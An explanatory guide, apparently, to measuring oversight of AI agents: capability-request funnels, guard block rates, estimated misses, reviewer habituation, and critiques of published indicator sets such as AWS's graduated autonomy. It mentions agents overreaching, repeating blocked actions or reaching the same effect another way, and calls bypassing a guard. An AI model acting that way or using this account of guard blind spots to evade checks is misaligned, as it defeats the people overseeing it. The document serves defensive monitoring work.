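The reports still gave the public information it wouldn't otherwise have had. Vogt himself called the data "really great for giving the public a sense of what's happening on the roads", as quoted in GM Authority's *GM Cruise Co-Founder And CTO Kyle Vogt Says It's Time For New AV Safety Metric* (2020). He said it was the only public safety metric for self-driving cars at the time.

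The descriptions were useful even where the rates weren't. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), the U.S. Department of Transportation used the reports to develop an initial classification of the causes of disengagements. Companies don't all have to count disengagements the same way for this to work, because a clear account of one failure can be informative by itself. The criticisms are much stronger against ranking companies than against studying why drivers intervened.

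#### What the new rules require

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles traveled among the data companies must report. Police can also notify a company when its vehicle appears to have broken a traffic law. From July 2026, the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

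In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department says it ended disengagement reporting because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". During testing, companies now report a takeover only when the driver responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. The department says the old rule covered any deactivation, including routine ones, but the rule's actual definition was narrower. This mismatch helps explain why companies counted differently.

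The new measure also requires someone to judge whether a system failure caused the takeover. It omits precautionary takeovers, some of which may have prevented a failure from becoming obvious. Industry groups had pushed for the change, and SVLG's *Public Comment Letter on revised AV Rules* welcomed it while objecting to the overall increase in reporting.

Hard braking is easier to count consistently. In February, the California DMV proposed defining it as a drop in speed of at least 3 meters per second, with deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Companies have little room to interpret this definition, but the count will include emergency stops that were the right response to a pedestrian.

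The new reports will also be more frequent. California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026), a draft, requires monthly reports on system failures during testing, starting 120 days after the rules take effect. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reports that an earlier draft also required quarterly reports from companies with deployment permits, whose vehicles the disengagement reports did not cover.

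## A working set of indicators and the response to each

Ten indicators cover most of the path from an agent's first request for a capability to the harmful calls that its guard misses. Each is easy to misread alone, so the table gives a second figure to report with it.

| Indicator | Exposure | Companion figure | First check when it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct proposals | Sessions | Resubmissions per proposal | Did the mix of tickets change? |
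| Conversion by stage | Proposals that reached the previous stage | Number and age of pending requests | Did technical faults or a new check cause the losses? |
| Weighted active capability | None, because it is a stock on one date | Number of capabilities with the highest scores | Which recent additions carry the most weight, and who approved them? |
| Unused capabilities | Capabilities active for at least 14 days | Number kept for rare emergencies | Did the related tickets close early? |
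| Rejection rate, by gate and reason | Requests the gate decided | Share of planted bad requests refused | Did the policy or the reviewers' prompt change? |
| Revocations for cause | Capability-days | Number of access reviews | Did an audit or a single faulty credential cause several? |
| Time to effective revocation | Revocations for cause | Share the team could not confirm | Did a sub-agent, scheduled job or second credential keep working? |
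| Block rate | Guarded calls | Share of sampled blocks that were correct | Did the guard's rules or scope change? |
| Repeated attempts after a block | Episodes of blocking | Share of episodes in which the agent got the same effect another way | Did the denial message change? |
| Estimated misses | Allowed calls | Number of calls reviewed and the upper limit | Did the sampling or the reviewers change? |

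*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines escalation precision as the share of escalations in which human review changed the outcome or confirmed a required approval boundary. If company policy requires approval for every escalated action, a reviewer who approves them all without reading would score 100%. Requests planted to test reviewers are a better check on whether they are paying attention.

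A team should first confirm that the log is complete and the guard is connected, then look at estimated misses, and only then interpret the block rate. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) also recommends a fixed order for its own six metrics, because a problem with one can invalidate another.

### Indicators that move together

#### Approvals and revocations both rise

Suppose approvals rise from 120 to 160 a month and revocations for cause rise from six to eight. The gate may be approving requests it should refuse, or the agent may just hold more capabilities that can go wrong. If capability-days rose from 1,500 to 2,000, the revocation rate is still 4 per 1,000 capability-days, which fits the second explanation.

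Eight events are too few to be conclusive, so the team should also run the original requests for those eight capabilities through the previous version of the automatic checks. If the old checks reject five of them, the new checks are probably too lax. The team should also look at approval dates, because an audit would mostly remove capabilities approved months ago.

#### Capability rises while blocks stay flat

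If the agent gains a lot of access and the guard still blocks about 150 calls a month, the agent may be using its new access properly. Or the calls it makes with that access may be bypassing the guard, as file edits did in Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode.

The team can check whether the guard sees calls to the new capabilities by counting those calls in the target systems' logs and seeing how many also appear in the guard's log. If the target systems recorded 2,000 calls and the guard examined 50, most calls are bypassing the guard. If it examined nearly all of them, the team can plant a few calls through the new tools to test whether the guard's rules cover them.

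The agent may also not have started using the new access, and an unused capability can't produce a block.

#### Rejections and decision times both fall

Reviewers may be deciding faster because the agent now makes narrow, well-explained requests, or because they have stopped reading them. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether review time increases with the complexity of the agent's work. A reviewer who spends four seconds on a request to read one table and just as long on a request to change the whole database probably isn't reading either.

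*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience.

The researchers considered three explanations for the rise in approval rates: justified trust, a growing backlog and habit. They favored habit because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, and they would expect reviewers with justified trust to keep inspecting as closely. This argument isn't decisive, because a reviewer who finds fewer defects will approve more and comment less even if she reads every line. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over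 the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But improvements in the agents' code could also explain the difference, and the study didn't measure code quality directly. Planting known defects in the code would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The study also shows that the time from submission to review can be a misleading measure of how long reviewers spend on a decision. The median rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because submissions waited longer in a queue. A team that measured only this interval might have concluded that reviewers were taking more care. The log should record when the reviewer opened the request as well as when she decided.

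### Why July's blocks halved

When the hypothetical operations team sees guard blocks halve in July, it can't yet tell whether the agent attempted fewer harmful actions or the guard became less strict, because it has no estimate of how many harmful actions the guard missed that month.

The team starts with the quick checks. The daily test call still produces a block, so the guard is connected. The mix of tickets is about the same, and no single stuck session accounts for June's higher total. However, the log shows a new version of the guard's policy from 1 July.

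The team then replays June's calls through July's guard, which blocks only 75 of the 150 calls that June's guard blocked. Two people review the other 75 and judge 15 of them harmful. June's guard blocked 30 harmful calls, so July's guard misses half of them.

When applied to July's calls, June's guard blocks 150, the same number as in June, so the whole fall in blocks comes from the looser rule rather than a change in the agent.

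#### The response

The team restores the old rule that day, but this only affects future calls. The 75 July calls that only the old guard would have blocked had already gone through, and 15 of them were harmful. The team reviews these 75 first because it can repair the damage, for example by restoring deleted orders. Another ten harmful calls are among the 4,850 that both guards allowed, and the team has to sample those calls to find them.

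The team also pauses new activations until it has sampled the allowed calls. The agent gained 110 capabilities in June, and adding more before the team knows how much harm got through would increase the possible damage. The pause delays some tickets and will lower the month's conversion from approval to activation, so the team should mark it on the chart. It doesn't affect the capabilities the agent already holds, so if most of the harmful calls came through one connector, the team should revoke that connector too.

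Before it sees the results, the team should decide what will end the pause. A sample can't prove that no misses remain, so a more practical condition is that the team has reviewed every allowed deletion and export, repaired the harm it found, and confirmed with planted calls that the restored guard catches the kinds of call July's guard missed.

Sending every guarded call to a person in the meantime could reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that when reviewers tire, safety is highest at an escalation rate below 100%.

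Restoring the old rule also brings back about 60 false alarms a month. If an engineer loosened the rule because of complaints about these alarms, it may be loosened again. To write a narrower rule, the engineer can look through the 75 disputed June calls for a feature that separates the 15 harmful ones from the 60 harmless ones. She should test the new rule on July's calls, since a rule designed around 75 examples may work only on those.

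### Published indicator sets

#### Zero-Trust for Agents

*Zero-Trust for Agents* (Bouzoukas, 2025) proposes seven indicators with targets. For safety-critical work, software should halt 95% of dangerous actions within five seconds of detecting them. At least 20% of a high-risk agent's actions should require approval or pass through a checkpoint, and at least 98% of credentials should be narrow in scope and expire within an hour. The other four indicators cover the completeness of the log, recovery from incidents, the range of abnormal behavior the checks cover, and how often sessions reach their limits.

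These indicators mostly measure whether controls exist and work quickly. None measures capability requests, rejections, revocations or misses. The halting time starts at detection, so harmful actions that nobody detects don't affect it. A team could also reach the 20% target by sending harmless reads through a checkpoint.

Bouzoukas says teams should adjust the targets to how much risk they will accept. He describes a test in which the controls should block at least 95% of known attacks and at most 2% of harmless prompts, but he reports no results. If a guard exactly met those limits on June's calls, it would block 38 of the 40 harmful ones and about 99 harmless ones, so only 28% of its blocks would be correct.

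#### AWS's graduated autonomy

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design in which the indicators determine what an agent may do. Software scores the agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. The score is weighted 25% for accuracy, 20% each for safety, consistency and compliance, and 15% for efficiency.

| Score | Permissions |
|---|---|
| 0–40 | Read and list only |
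| 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| 91–100 | Full access, with review only afterwards |

To move up a tier, an agent must stay at least five points above that tier's lower limit for the whole window. Demotion is immediate, so an agent loses permissions faster than it gains them. The safety score also has its own minimum. Without it, an agent that scored zero on safety and perfectly on everything else would total 80, enough for the second-highest tier.

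The 50-call window is short for a busy agent. At June's average pace, the operations agent fills it in about 22 minutes. In June, 0.8% of guarded calls were harmful. At that rate, even a window made up entirely of guarded calls would have about a two in three chance of containing no harmful call.

The safety score also depends on how often human reviewers reject the agent's proposed actions. If they reject 30%, the score can't exceed 70. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, more informative prompts raised the rejection rate from 27% to 45% for the same mix of requests. Under AWS's rule, that would lower the maximum score from 73 to 55 with no change in the agent. If reviewers approved everything, their decisions would not limit the score.

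AWS plants test cases among real traffic and keeps the results out of its production metrics, which is good practice. But these cases check which tools the agent calls, not whether reviewers are paying attention. AWS offers the weights and tiers as a starting template and gives no test results for them.

#### Targets without field tests

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) also has ten indicators, each with a target, a typical warning sign and an action. For controlling agents' actions, it calls for catching at least 99% of attacks and wrongly denying less than 0.5% of legitimate actions, measured by replaying labeled examples. It describes these as design targets, and they are demanding. Auto mode would meet the second with its reported false-alarm rate of 0.4%, but it missed 17% of real cases of overreach. By the rule of three, a team would have to run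 about 300 attacks without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its guard catches at least 99% of similar ones.

Small test sets can't support claims like that. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a tutorial, tunes its guards on 16 examples. One guard gets a perfect score, but even 16 catches in 16 attacks would leave the lower 95% Wilson limit on its detection rate at 81%. Another guard, meant to detect off-topic prompts, flags some prompts but keeps scoring zero as the software repeatedly lowers the guard's threshold. A person should check the labels and the guard's instructions before lowering the threshold again.

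*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* labels each threshold by its origin, such as "expert-derived" or "assumption". One threshold is that the median time to revoke credentials should be at most 14 days at the second of four maturity levels and 48 hours at the highest. The supporting evidence comes from simulations with assumed event rates. In the simulated medium-sized organization without governance, the share of agents without an active owner predicted the next month's incidents fairly well, with a correlation of 0.60. In the large organization, the correlation was about −0.47, so a higher share of ownerless agents tended to precede fewer incidents.

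*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes 11 metrics but reports no measurements from a deployed system. It recommends keeping the share of actions escalated to people within a target range, because a very low rate can mean too little review and a very high one can exhaust reviewers. The range depends on the company's policy and the threats it faces. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) also reports no measured detection or false-alarm rates, and says its settings depend on the domain.

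A team can borrow definitions from these proposals, but it should set its thresholds according to its own baseline and how much harm a missed problem would do.

### Ownership and review

Every indicator needs one named owner of its definition. The owner decides, for example, whether a timeout counts as a block, and records the date of any change. *Beyond Component Testing* notes that a rate of unsafe actions also requires stated rules, named labelers and a measure of how often they agree. The owner should keep these with the definition.

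The owner shouldn't benefit when the number looks better. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that people who oversee an agent should not gain when its output is approved, and the same reasoning applies to definitions. If a manager's bonus depends on a low block rate, someone else should decide what counts as a block. In a large company, the owner could work in security or risk management. The engineers who maintain the guard should advise on definitions and announce changes in advance, but shouldn't be able to redefine a miss on their own.

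How often to review an indicator depends on how quickly harm could build up and how much data there is.

| When | What to review |
|---|---|
| Daily | Severe events, the guard's test call and unconfirmed revocations |
| Weekly | Blocks, repeated attempts, rejections and pending requests |
| Monthly | The funnel, active and unused capabilities, revocation rates and estimated misses |
| Quarterly | Definitions, weights and alert thresholds |
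| After a change of model or guard | Replayed calls and planted calls |

With six revocations a month, a weekly rate would be based on only one or two events, so reviewing the rate monthly is enough. The team should still investigate the cause of each revocation when it happens. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* treats a short half-life, where the effect of a change fades quickly, as a sign that reviews are too infrequent. If new instructions reduce repeated attempts for only a week, a monthly review would find the problem late.

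A small team should begin with fewer indicators, because each one takes time to maintain and investigate. Reviewing 500 allowed calls a month, at two minutes each, takes almost 17 hours. The team could reasonably start with the block rate, a small review of the riskiest allowed calls, a list of the most powerful active capabilities, and a test that revocation works. It doesn't need an acquisition funnel for an agent with a fixed set of tools. If the agent can request access, the team could add rejection rates next, once there are enough requests to compare.

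The log should contain the full set of fields from the beginning, because a team can calculate a new indicator from old records but usually can't recover a reason code or policy version that nobody recorded.
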